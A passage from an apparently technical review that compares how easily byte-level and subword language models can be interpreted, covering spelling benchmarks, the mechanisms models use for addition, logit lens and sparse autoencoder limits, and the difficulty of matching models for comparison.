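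However, every word in the test had exactly five letters, and the model's input at each position includes additional embeddings for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. At the last letter of each word, the five-byte embedding therefore depended on exactly that word, even before the first layer. The model may have used information from that position partly because the input there already represented the whole word. A test with words of different lengths, or on a model without the extra embeddings, could settle this.

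Attention maps also show only part of how information moves in this model. Three quarters of its layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention, and these layers could combine the letters of a word without the maps showing it.

### Running a quarter of the layers on groups of bytes

Attention patterns can't establish whether the gathered vectors are enough for the rest of the computation. Wang and colleagues therefore forced some layers to work with groups of bytes, without retraining the model. The procedure had four steps:

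1. A smaller byte model read the prompt, and a new span started wherever it found the next byte hard to predict. The researchers set the threshold so that there was about one span for every four bytes.
2. The main model ran normally up to a chosen layer, which gave a hidden state hᵢ for every byte i.
3. The states in each span were averaged into one vector, and the next several layers processed only these averages.
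4. The change Δ that those layers made to a span's vector was added back to the individual bytes, and the remaining layers ran normally.

For a byte at position i, the last step gives

ĥᵢ = hᵢ + Δⱼ,

where j is the latest span that had ended by position i. In a prompt of 400 bytes, the selected layers would thus process about 100 vectors instead of 400.

Wang and colleagues tried averaging in many different sets of layers. Performance suffered when the averaging began early and started to recover when it began at about layer 17. When they averaged in layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, the model performed almost as well as usual on general-knowledge questions, spelling tasks and questions about images.

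The same averaging damaged a comparable subword model at almost every choice of layers, and Wang and colleagues conclude that tolerating it is a property of byte models. But the comparison is uneven, because a span held about four units in both models. Four bytes are usually part of a word, while four subword tokens in this model come to about 18 bytes, or roughly three English words, so averaging them destroys far more information. If the spans were the same length in bytes, the subword model would hardly need any averaging, because one of its tokens already covers such a span.

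The result for the byte model doesn't depend on that comparison. Its late layers can do most of their computation on groups of letters, which contradicts a strict reading of premise 2. Single letters may still matter there, because the procedure adds to each byte's own state without replacing it, so the last layer still has access to the letters. The averaging also applied only to the prompt, and each byte of the answer remained a separate span.

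The results from the early layers are more favourable to premise 2. Averaging did harm there, so the separate positions must have held details that an average loses. The subword models that Busigin and Pinter tested had mostly finished assembling words within the first 30% of their layers. In this byte model, averaging became tolerable only after more than half of its layers. The two experiments measure different things, but they suggest that a byte model may keep information about individual positions for longer.

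This is of limited help to a researcher studying layer 24. That layer can work with vectors for groups of letters, much as a subword model does, but no vocabulary lists those groups, so the logit lens can only rank single bytes.

### The letters remain available

The same byte models spell almost perfectly, so they keep access to the letters even though they form larger units. Wang and colleagues tested them on CUTE, the benchmark on which subword models often failed to insert or reorder characters. The table gives scores for the one-billion-parameter models.

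| Task | Subword model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling a real word | 68.6% | 99.8% |
| Spelling a random string | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Inserting letters into a real word | 23.2% | 99.2% |
| Inserting letters into a random string | 92.2% | 100.0% |
| Swapping letters in a real word | 9.6% | 99.6% |
| Swapping letters in a random string | 73.1% | 100.0% |
| Swapping words in a sentence | 97.5% | 98.0% |

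The subword model averaged 76.4% across all 19 versions of the tasks, and the byte model averaged 99.6%. The gap narrowed from 29 points at 200 million parameters to 19 points at three billion, but the smallest byte model still averaged 99.2%, compared with 80.8% for the largest subword model.

The results on random strings help explain the subword model's errors. The model could usually insert a letter into a meaningless string, which its tokenizer presumably cuts into very short pieces, but it failed on real words, which it receives in larger pieces. It had therefore learned how to insert a letter but often lacked information about how the words were spelled. Both models had practised tasks like these in their final stage of training, so the scores reflect what each can learn with practice, and a model without that practice might do worse.

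An explanation of how the byte model answers spelling questions can therefore start from its input. But CUTE measures only whether the answers are right, and nobody has yet traced how the model produces them.

### Can people read the boundaries a model learns?

If byte models form their own larger units, perhaps people could read those instead. One way to find these units is to look at where the model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured their byte model's loss on each byte of ordinary text. The loss was below 0.1 bits for 57% of the bytes, so the model gave the correct byte a probability of at least 93%. For 7% of the bytes, the loss was above 4 bits, which is a probability of less than one in sixteen.

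Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses over the stretches of text that a subword tokenizer would treat as single tokens, and the resulting distribution closely matched that of their subword model. A typical token therefore contains one or more bytes that are hard to predict and others that are easy. The Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net, which group bytes explicitly, had almost the same distribution of losses as the flat byte model, with losses below 0.1 bits on 56% to 59% of bytes.

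This weakens one objection to premise 3. A byte model makes many more predictions than a subword model, but in more than half of them the next byte is nearly certain. Someone explaining an answer could concentrate on the places where several bytes were plausible.

Boundaries of this kind are easy to misread because they don't always match morphemes. After "three dog", the next letter is almost certainly *s*, so a rule based on uncertainty would not start a new span there and would group the plural ending with the stem. After *ca*, the next letter could be *t*, *r*, *n* or *p*, so a boundary could fall inside *cat*, which is a single morpheme. The grouping also depends on the sentence, since the same *s* might be less certain after "one or more dog" and begin a new span.

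Charformer and H-Net learn their groupings during training instead of deriving them from uncertainty. A researcher can inspect these groupings directly, without searching for a neuron that marks boundaries. But H-Net's rule only compares neighbouring vectors, and its target compression rate could move a boundary for reasons unrelated to the word. To find out what a chunk represents, a researcher would still have to decode the vector that the main network receives.

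## Arithmetic with single digits and with multi-digit tokens

Addition is a good test of premise 3, that readable units make a computation easier to trace, because researchers have studied both models that read numbers digit by digit and models that read whole numbers as single tokens. Addition also favors the premise, because a digit in a given position, unlike a letter, has a fixed meaning (the 5 in 57 means five tens), and schools teach a correct procedure for combining digits.

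Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 split every number into digits. Llama 3.1 has a token for each number from 0 to 999, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has one for each number up to 361. Both Llama 3.1 and GPT-J still have to split longer numbers.

### One sum, two computations

A model with digit tokens reads "57 + 68 =" as six tokens and writes 1, 2 and 5 in three steps. The schoolbook method starts on the right, where 7 + 8 = 15 gives a 5 and a carry of 1, and then adds the tens, 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must first compute whether the tens column produces a carry. Here the tens digits are enough to determine that, because 5 + 6 = 11, but in 57 + 43 they add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry.

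A model with whole-number tokens reads "57 + 68 =" as four tokens and writes 125 as one. It can add without seeing separate digits by placing each number on several circles. On a circle with period 10, 57 sits seven tenths of the way round and 68 sits eight tenths of the way round. Adding these distances gives one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, where numbers ending in 5 sit.

| Period of the circle | Position of 57 | Position of 68 | Position of the sum | Possible answers |
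|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 57 | 68 | 25 | 25, 125, 225 and so on |

A rough estimate of the sum's size then picks out 125. This procedure has no carry.

### Small models trained on digits

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. For each middle digit of the answer, the heads attend to three neighbouring columns. One head adds the two digits in the answer digit's own column, ignoring carries. Another detects whether the column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9, in which case it would pass on a carry from further right. The third detects a carry one column beyond that. The feed-forward step combines the three results.

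This model would receive the example sum as 00057 + 00068. The hundreds digits add up to 0 and the tens column carries 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 1.

Quirke and Barez tested this account by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. When they did this to all heads at one position, the model usually got only the next digit of the answer wrong. On questions without carries, replacing the output of the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing the output of either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

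Quirke and Barez's account has gaps. The feed-forward step would have to store the right digit for each of 60 combinations of results, and they did not test whether it does. They also did not work out how the model computes the first digits of the answer. But their account correctly predicted that the model would handle sums like 445 + 555 badly. In this sum, a carry starts in the units column and passes through two columns that each add up to 9. The thousands digit therefore depends on a column three places away, which is further than any of the heads attend.

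In a follow-up, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, added more of these hard cases to the training data and trained 46 small models, mostly with two or three layers. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The researchers then worked out a procedure that fits what they saw inside the accurate models. It gives each column one of three labels:

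- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, so there is no carry.
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so there is a carry.
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9.

A column labelled U takes its value from the column to its right, except that a sum of 9 in the units column counts as 0. For 445 + 555, the labels are U, U and 1, so the carry reaches the thousands.

An automated search found components for every required subtask in all 27 accurate models that can add. In four models, Quirke and colleagues swapped internal states between sums. Swaps that changed only the deciding carry changed only the digit that depended on it. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 components they had identified and replaced the other 104 with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. They still do not know whether any single head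 selects the column that decides a carry, but they have nearly recovered the mechanism for addition.

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that two-layer models split addition in a similar way. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines where carries are needed and applies them. The paper reports "suggestive evidence" of the same arrangement in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

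### Circles in pretrained models

Large models trained on general text add whole-number tokens in a less familiar way. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL after further training on sums of numbers up to 260. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and feed-forward step. For 15 + 93, some steps gave higher scores to all numbers close to 108, while others gave higher scores to numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2, which selects all even numbers. Whole-number tokens made this analysis easier because the logit lens could rank complete answers instead of single digits.

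A Fourier transform separates these patterns into waves. Long-period waves indicate the approximate size of the answer, and those with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 indicate remainders. Zhou and colleagues removed one group of waves at a time and measured accuracy, which was 99.7% before any removal.

| Removed from | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
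| Feed-forward steps | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this explanation. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward steps produced answers that were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. When the short waves were removed from attention instead, the answers were off by less than 6.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without further training. They describe the hidden state for a number a as

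h(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ,

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

where the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix that converts these nine numbers into a full hidden state. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. With the number a itself as a further coordinate, the circle stretches into a helix, like a spiral staircase.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden state at that number. They then measured how much the score of the intended answer rose, using the best layer for each replacement:

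| Replacement | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The real hidden state for the right number | 8.34 |
| The nine-number helix | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

So the helix preserves most of the information that GPT-J uses to add. Attention heads, mainly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

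The account does not explain how the network combines the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses an identity from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On the circle with period 10, the angle for 57 is 252° and the angle for 68 is 288°. The identity gives (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −1, the cosine of half a turn, which again means the answer ends in 5. The researchers could not isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 than in GPT-J, so the most detailed explanation is of a weaker model. GPT-J solved only 80.5% of the sums, while Llama 3.1 solved 98.0%.

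The two studies also differ on which components do the arithmetic. In GPT-2-XL, attention mainly computed the remainders, whereas in GPT-J the feed-forward steps did most of the adding. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a model that works out a month by adding 6 and 8 in parallel on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and reports an intervention on those circles as causal evidence.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar split between size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as two pathways, one that estimates the rough size of the result and one that produces the units digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, which gives 95. For 57 + 68, a rough estimate would be enough, because 125 is the only number between 116 and 134 that ends in 5.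 When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, so its explanation again did not match the computation.

### Digits inside models that never receive them

Baeumel and colleagues also found digit-by-digit processing in models with whole-number tokens. For each digit column, they identified a group of neurons in the feed-forward steps whose activity depends on the digits in that column. They then swapped the activity of one group between two sums. For example, inserting the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. The table shows how often addition answers changed exactly as intended.

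| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

So these models represent and process digits that do not appear as separate units in their input. However, in Llama 3 8B, the groups together contained on average about 60% of the neurons in each layer. The groups also don't seem to handle carries. When the inserted units should have produced a carry, the model usually changed the units digit and left the tens digit unchanged.

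The circle and digit-group explanations are partly compatible, since a number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its units digit. But Baeumel and colleagues write that there is still no unified account of how language models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the competing explanations by following addition through Llama 3 8B layer by layer.

### Large models that read digits

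If digit tokens were the main source of clarity, large models that use them should be easier to explain than large models that do not. Baeumel and colleagues repeated their search on Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. They examined the model just before it wrote the hundreds digit in three-digit sums without carries. Once information about both numbers had arrived, the group of neurons for the hundreds digit contained 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer. The group for the tens digit was large in only four layers, and there was no group for the units digit.

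Baeumel and colleagues explain this by the model's task: at each step it only has to produce the next digit, perhaps after checking for a carry from the column to the right, and it can leave the rest for later steps. Digit tokens therefore make each step simpler, but they did not confine the calculation to a few neurons. Swapping the hundreds group changed the digit very reliably, but Baeumel and colleagues call this result "somewhat trivial" because the swap replaced most of the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 also has to assemble its digits into numbers, a step that models with whole-number tokens can skip.

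Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carries in Qwen3-4B, which also reads single digits. The model added three ten-digit numbers and wrote 86% of the digits correctly. Its hidden states did not represent a carry simply as 0, 1 or 2, but as a continuous quantity that the researchers call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 57 + 68, Φ = 11/10 + 15/100 = 1.25, so the carry is 1.

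Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds it down. As this predicts, errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number. A curve based on this idea fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80), with a typical noise of about 0.05. Noise of that size would rarely cause an error when Φ is 1.25. But for the thousands digit, Φ is exactly 1 in 445 + 555, which has a carry, and 0.999 in 444 + 555, which does not. Long runs of nines, which defeated the one-layer model, should therefore be difficult for Qwen3 too.

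The carry was also the weak point in other tests. When the researchers combined the true carry with a column sum that a probe read from the hidden state, they got the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with a carry read by a probe. When they pushed hidden states towards a higher or lower carry, answers near a rounding threshold changed after a smaller push than answers far from one.

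Wen and colleagues say that single-digit tokens helped them because they could match each visible digit directly with an internal state. They expect carries to be harder to separate in models with multi-digit tokens, but they did not test this. Most of their evidence comes from the model's last layer. This evidence shows how the model represents a carry shortly before writing a digit, but not which heads and neurons computed it.

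### Does the clarity come from the digits?

The most complete explanations are of small models trained only on arithmetic and given single digits. Separating these factors also requires small models that read whole numbers. Earlier work studied one-layer transformers of this kind, trained on modular addition, where sums start again from zero at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of adding on circles from that work.

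| Units | Trained only on arithmetic | Trained on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Subtasks located and carries traced (Quirke and colleagues) | Carry decoded in the last layer, its computation not traced (Wen and colleagues) |
| Whole numbers | Adding on circles in one-layer models | Helix followed from input to answer, the adding step not isolated (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |

Among the models trained on general text, those with digit tokens are no better explained than the others. If anything, the account of GPT-J covers more of the network than the account of Qwen3. Researchers have explained both kinds of small model in detail, but the digit models are easier to follow because their attention maps show which columns each head attends to and their subtasks are familiar from school. The circles in the other small models took more mathematics to discover, and some one-layer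 models use a different procedure, known as the "Pizza" algorithm.

How easily a small digit model can be interpreted also depends on factors other than the unit it reads, including how many attention heads it has and how many tasks it learns. Quirke and Barez could train their model with two, three or four heads, and chose three because the attention pattern was easiest to read. With two heads, one head seemed to do several jobs, and with four, two heads appeared to share a single job. In the follow-up, Quirke and colleagues copied an addition model into a larger network and trained it on subtraction as well. Most of the copied components took on two or three jobs. For example, a component that had added the digits in a column typically also learned to subtract them in either order. The researchers' map of components also became less complete. In a six-digit model, the mapped components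 preserved only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, until the researchers added about ten heads they had missed because other heads could do the same work.

Training on a single task does not guarantee a neat mechanism either. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL only on addition, starting from random weights, it showed no periodic features and solved only 94.4% of the sums, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way solved 54%, but it solved 100% when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model. The periodic features therefore depend on what the embeddings learned from general text, not just on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

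The apparent clarity of digit models seems to come mostly from their small size and narrow training. Digit tokens help to a lesser extent by giving researchers a visible column to match with each internal result. This judgement rests on comparisons across different models and sums, since none of these studies trained the same network on the same sums with both kinds of token.

Splitting numbers into digits may also help interpretability more than splitting words into letters would. Any correct method of addition has to account for column sums and carries, so Quirke and Barez could list the subtasks in advance and knew what to look for in each attention head. A researcher studying how a character model interprets "unhappiness" can read every letter but has no comparable list of intermediate results to look for.

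## Why the two kinds of model are hard to compare

Even if two networks are trained on the same text, one with bytes and one with subword tokens, it is hard to tell which is easier to explain. Many interpretability tools give their results in the model's own vocabulary, which the two networks don't share. The networks are also hard to match in both size and computation, because a byte model needs several times as much computation as a subword model of the same size to read the same text.

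### Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

The logit lens takes the hidden state h after some layer and computes

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and W is the output matrix, with one row for each vocabulary entry. The result ranks the vocabulary and can't contain anything else.

After "The capital of France is", a subword model's hidden state can read out as *Paris*, since a token usually includes the space before the word. A byte model has to write the space first, and its hidden state then reads out as *P*, which also begins *Prague* and *Pretoria*. A researcher who sees *P* emerge in a middle layer can't tell whether the model already represents Paris at that point or only a first letter.

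The subword lens has a milder form of the same problem. When a city's name is split into several tokens, the lens shows only the first. The gap between the two kinds of model is therefore widest for common English words and narrower in languages such as Turkish, where tokenizers cut words into small fragments.

The size of the output matrix also matters. In the one-billion-parameter byte model that Wang and colleagues trained, a hidden state contains 1,792 numbers, but the output matrix has only 256 rows, so the ranking can depend on at most 256 directions in the hidden state. Two states that differ only in the other 1,536 directions produce the same ranking. The matching subword model's output matrix has 49,152 rows, enough to cover every direction.

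Researchers can work around this. Kaplan and colleagues inserted a single hidden state into a prompt that asked Llama 2 to repeat a word, and the model wrote the word out. A byte model could do the same over several steps, one letter at a time. Researchers could also train a probe to recognise whole words, but they would have to choose the words in advance and collect examples of each. A large part of the logit lens's appeal is that it requires neither a word list nor examples.

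Newer readouts raise the same issue. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes patterns in Claude's hidden states that it calls the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". A readout that names whole concepts would be very useful in a byte model, provided that it can name things outside the vocabulary. Otherwise, it would return single bytes, as the logit lens does.

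### Four times as many positions

A sparse autoencoder doesn't use the output matrix, but it does depend on how the model divides the text. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual training loss for a hidden state h as

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z contains the activations of the features, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h, and λ sets the penalty on activation. Each position in the text normally counts as one training example, as *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes for its own autoencoders.

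The subword tokenizer in Wang and colleagues' study averages 4.56 bytes per token. A million training examples therefore cover 4.56 million bytes of text for the subword model but only one million for the byte model, so the byte autoencoder would be trained on fewer examples of any rare concept. Giving both autoencoders the same text would remove this disadvantage, but the byte autoencoder would then have 4.56 times as many examples to process. Many of those would come from the middle of a word, and because the loss weights all positions equally, the autoencoder might use many of its features to represent spelling. This seems to be untested, as a search of research preprints found no sparse autoencoder trained on a byte or character language model.

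Explanations of a byte model would also be longer. The Gemma autoencoder in which Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption had an average of 59 active features per position. At four bytes per token, a 400-byte passage has 100 token positions, and so about 5,900 active features to look through. A byte model with an equally sparse autoencoder would have 400 positions and about 23,600 active features.

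Circuit diagrams, which show active features as points and their influence on later features as arrows, can grow even faster. The number of position pairs that attention can link rises from 5,050 for 100 tokens to 80,200 for 400 bytes. With 59 features at each position, there are about 18 million possible arrows between two layers of the subword model and 279 million in the byte model. Researchers discard nearly all of these as too weak to matter. The number of important arrows may grow much more slowly, but researchers still have to search through more candidates to find them.

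### Features for longer spans

One remedy is to describe a whole stretch of text with a single set of features. Der, Kamath and Thompson tried this in *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They averaged the hidden states over one turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Their autoencoder produces one set of active features for the entire turn, whereas an ordinary one produces a set for every token.

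In one example, a model had to name the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. It answered 95, but the correct answer is 88. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged autoencoder's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Der and colleagues then used another language model to judge the features. It rated the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with ordinary features, which often identify specific words, compared with 74% with turn-averaged ones.

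In *Beyond Token Scale*, a separate study from the one on byte models, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used shorter spans of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B and averaged the hidden states in each span before encoding them. They sampled 1,000 features at random and looked at ten passages from different documents that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of the passages shared a concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could not explain. In the autoencoder for averaged spans, 34.8% of the features passed, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary one.

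The averaged features also relied less on particular words. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes a change of plan without a typical cue such as "wait". After the researchers removed such cues from written reasoning, the averaged features still detected 66% of the places where a model reversed course, while ordinary features detected less than 5%.

Both studies used subword models, but averaging would make a comparison with byte models easier. A span of 128 tokens is about 584 bytes, and an autoencoder of this kind would represent it with the same number of features in either model. However, averaging blurs the individual positions. This would matter most for a byte model, because its main advantage is that a researcher can see each letter separately.

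### Equal in size or equal in compute

Even if the tools gave comparable results, a researcher would still have to decide which byte model to compare with which subword model. Wang and colleagues found that byte models did better at equal size and subword models did better at equal compute, but their main comparison gave extra training aids only to the byte models.

They also trained both kinds of model with and without these aids and fitted a curve to each set of results:

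L = E + A·M^(−α) + B·V^(−β)

L is the loss in bits per byte, M the computation per position, and V the number of bytes of training text. The other symbols are fitted constants. For a training budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the curves give the following lowest losses:

| Training aids | Byte model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model has them | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Both models have them | 1.12 | 1.06 |

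Subword models therefore do better at equal compute in both rows. At equal size, the byte model does slightly better. With 300 million parameters, about 13 billion bytes of text and no aids, the curves give 1.08 for the byte model and 1.10 for the subword model. That gap is small enough for errors in the fit to matter, and the byte model needs nearly six times as much compute as the subword model.

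Another experiment suggests that computation explains much of the byte models' advantage at equal size. Wang and colleagues trained subword models that pass the text through the same layers four times, which adds computation but no parameters. These models closed most of the gap in bits per byte and answered more questions correctly than ordinary byte models.

Each way of matching the two models can bias a comparison of their interpretability. A byte model with as many parameters as the subword model processes the same sentence using over four times as many positions. If its hidden states were easier to decode, the extra computation could be the reason. A byte model that uses the same amount of compute has to be smaller or process less text, and the arithmetic studies suggest that small models are easier to explain whatever units they use. Running a subword model's layers several times would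 match both size and compute, but it would change the architecture under study.

Existing sets of models don't solve the problem either. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses TokSuite, a public collection of models with about one billion parameters each, trained with 14 tokenizers, one of which works on bytes. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is 100 billion bytes of text for the byte model but would be 456 billion for a model whose tokenizer has 4.56 bytes per token.

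When Minixhofer and colleagues converted subword models to bytes, each original and its converted version were closer to a matched pair, because the byte version inherits the subword version's layers. But the byte version also learns to place boundaries where the old tokenizer would have. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) found that the two sets of boundaries barely differ. Comparing such a pair would therefore show little about how a byte model organises text when it isn't trained to follow a tokenizer's boundaries.

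Haltiuk proposes an experiment that would come closer. A researcher would retrain the part of a converted model that places the boundaries while keeping the model's next-byte predictions fixed. Since all byte models assign probabilities to the same 256 values, the researcher could measure exactly how much the predictions changed. If the method worked, the grouping of bytes could vary while the model's abilities stayed nearly the same. Haltiuk has not yet run the experiment and expects it to be difficult, because new boundaries change the vectors that the main network receives.

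### Bits per byte

Researchers could instead match models by how well they predict text. Losses per token are no use for this, since a token is longer than a byte. Bits per byte corrects for the difference in length:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (bits per token)

But the measure is not neutral between tokenizers, as Schaeffer and Koyejo show with models that have learned nothing. With modern methods of setting the starting weights, an untrained model gives almost the same probability to every vocabulary entry, so each token costs log₂ of the vocabulary size. With Wang and colleagues' two vocabularies, this gives:

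| Vocabulary | Tokens per byte | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 49,152 subwords | 1 ÷ 4.56 = 0.219 | 15.58 | 3.42 |

Before any training, the subword model scores much better than the byte model because its tokenizer was built using data on which strings are common. If *happiness* with the space before it is one token, the untrained subword model gives it a probability of 1 in 49,152. The untrained byte model must predict the same string as ten separate bytes, which gives it a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰.

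The size of this head start varies with the vocabulary and the language. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models had the lowest bits per byte, 3.24, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries. The best vocabulary size was 504 entries for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, they found no optimum up to a million entries.

Subtracting the head start shows how much each model learned, which is different from how well it predicts the text. At the budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the byte model without aids improved from 8 to about 1.15 bits per byte, a gain of 6.85. The subword model improved from 3.42 to about 1.07, a gain of 2.35. By this measure the byte model learned almost three times as much, yet it still predicts the text less well.

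Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can avoid such a choice. One would want a measure with three properties:

- With a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

The properties conflict when the text really comes from the untrained subword model. The first property requires this model to score better than a subword model that copies the untrained byte model's predictions. The second requires the copy to score the same as the untrained byte model. The untrained subword model therefore scores better than the untrained byte model, which violates the third property. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third.

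Bits per byte is still a valid measure of prediction. It correctly gives the number of bits a tokenizer and a model together need to encode a text, and training can overcome a poor start. The greater danger when comparing explanations is assuming that two models with equal bits per byte are equally capable. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that have the same 24-layer architecture and training documents but use 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with its scores on those benchmarks. The strongest correlation was −0.30, for mathematical word problems, while the correlation for a test of grammar was +0.02.

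Multiple-choice questions show why the two can diverge. The cost of the correct answer has two parts:

−log₂ p(correct) = −log₂ p(any option) − log₂ [p(correct) ÷ p(any option)]

Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/16 and the wrong options 1/16 in total, while another gives them 1/64 and 1/64. The correct answer takes 4 bits under the first model and 6 bits under the second. But when the choice is limited to the listed options, both models give the correct one a probability of one half. The extra 2 bits come from the first part of the formula, which measures the total probability a model gives to the options as worded. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this part accounted for most of the differences in bits per byte between tokenizers in 49 released models.

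Tomasz Limisiewicz, who works on byte models, replied that researchers should measure bits per byte on held-out training text, where it gives a good early signal of performance. But the signal depends on the choice of text. On a held-out mixture of web pages, mathematics and code, models with lower bits per byte tended to score higher on the word problems (rank correlation −0.65), while on multilingual text they tended to do worse on grammar and on one programming test. Run-to-run noise in the scores weakens all these correlations. The 85 tokenizers also had vocabularies of 64,000 to 200,000 entries, so the results are weak evidence about byte models.

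### Pooling letters into words

A probe for a property of words, such as grammatical number, needs one vector per word. A subword model often has one, but a byte model has one for every letter. The researcher can use the last letter's vector or average the vectors of all the letters, and this choice can affect which model appears easier to decode.

In a simple example, a probe has to distinguish *cats* from four-letter singular words. At a position that carries this information, a plural word produces a signal of +1 and a singular word −1, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The probe labels a word plural if the result is above zero, so its accuracy is Φ(signal size ÷ noise), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging four positions halves the noise if it is independent at each position. But if only the last letter carries the signal, averaging also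 divides the signal by four.

| Where the byte model holds the information | Last letter | Average of four letters |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the last letter | 84% | 69% |
| At all four letters | 84% | 98% |

A subword model that holds the same information in a single token for *cats* would score 84% under both methods. The byte model could therefore look better, worse or the same, although the information at its last letter does not change. Feeding all four vectors to the probe would avoid having to choose a method, but the probe would have four times as many inputs and could more easily fit chance patterns.

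Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) had to make this decision in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, which compares ByT5 with mT5, a related Google model that uses subwords. They tested whether probes could predict number, case, gender and tense in 17 languages. For both models, probes were more accurate with the last unit's vector than with the average, as Belinkov and colleagues had found in translation networks.

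Averaged over all the tests, mT5 scored 82.6% and ByT5 82.9%. The near tie hides large differences between languages:

| Language | mT5 (subwords) | ByT5 (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 67.8% | 87.5% |
| French | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| English | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Turkish | 94.8% | 83.7% |
| Arabic (one test) | 66.2% | 49.3% |

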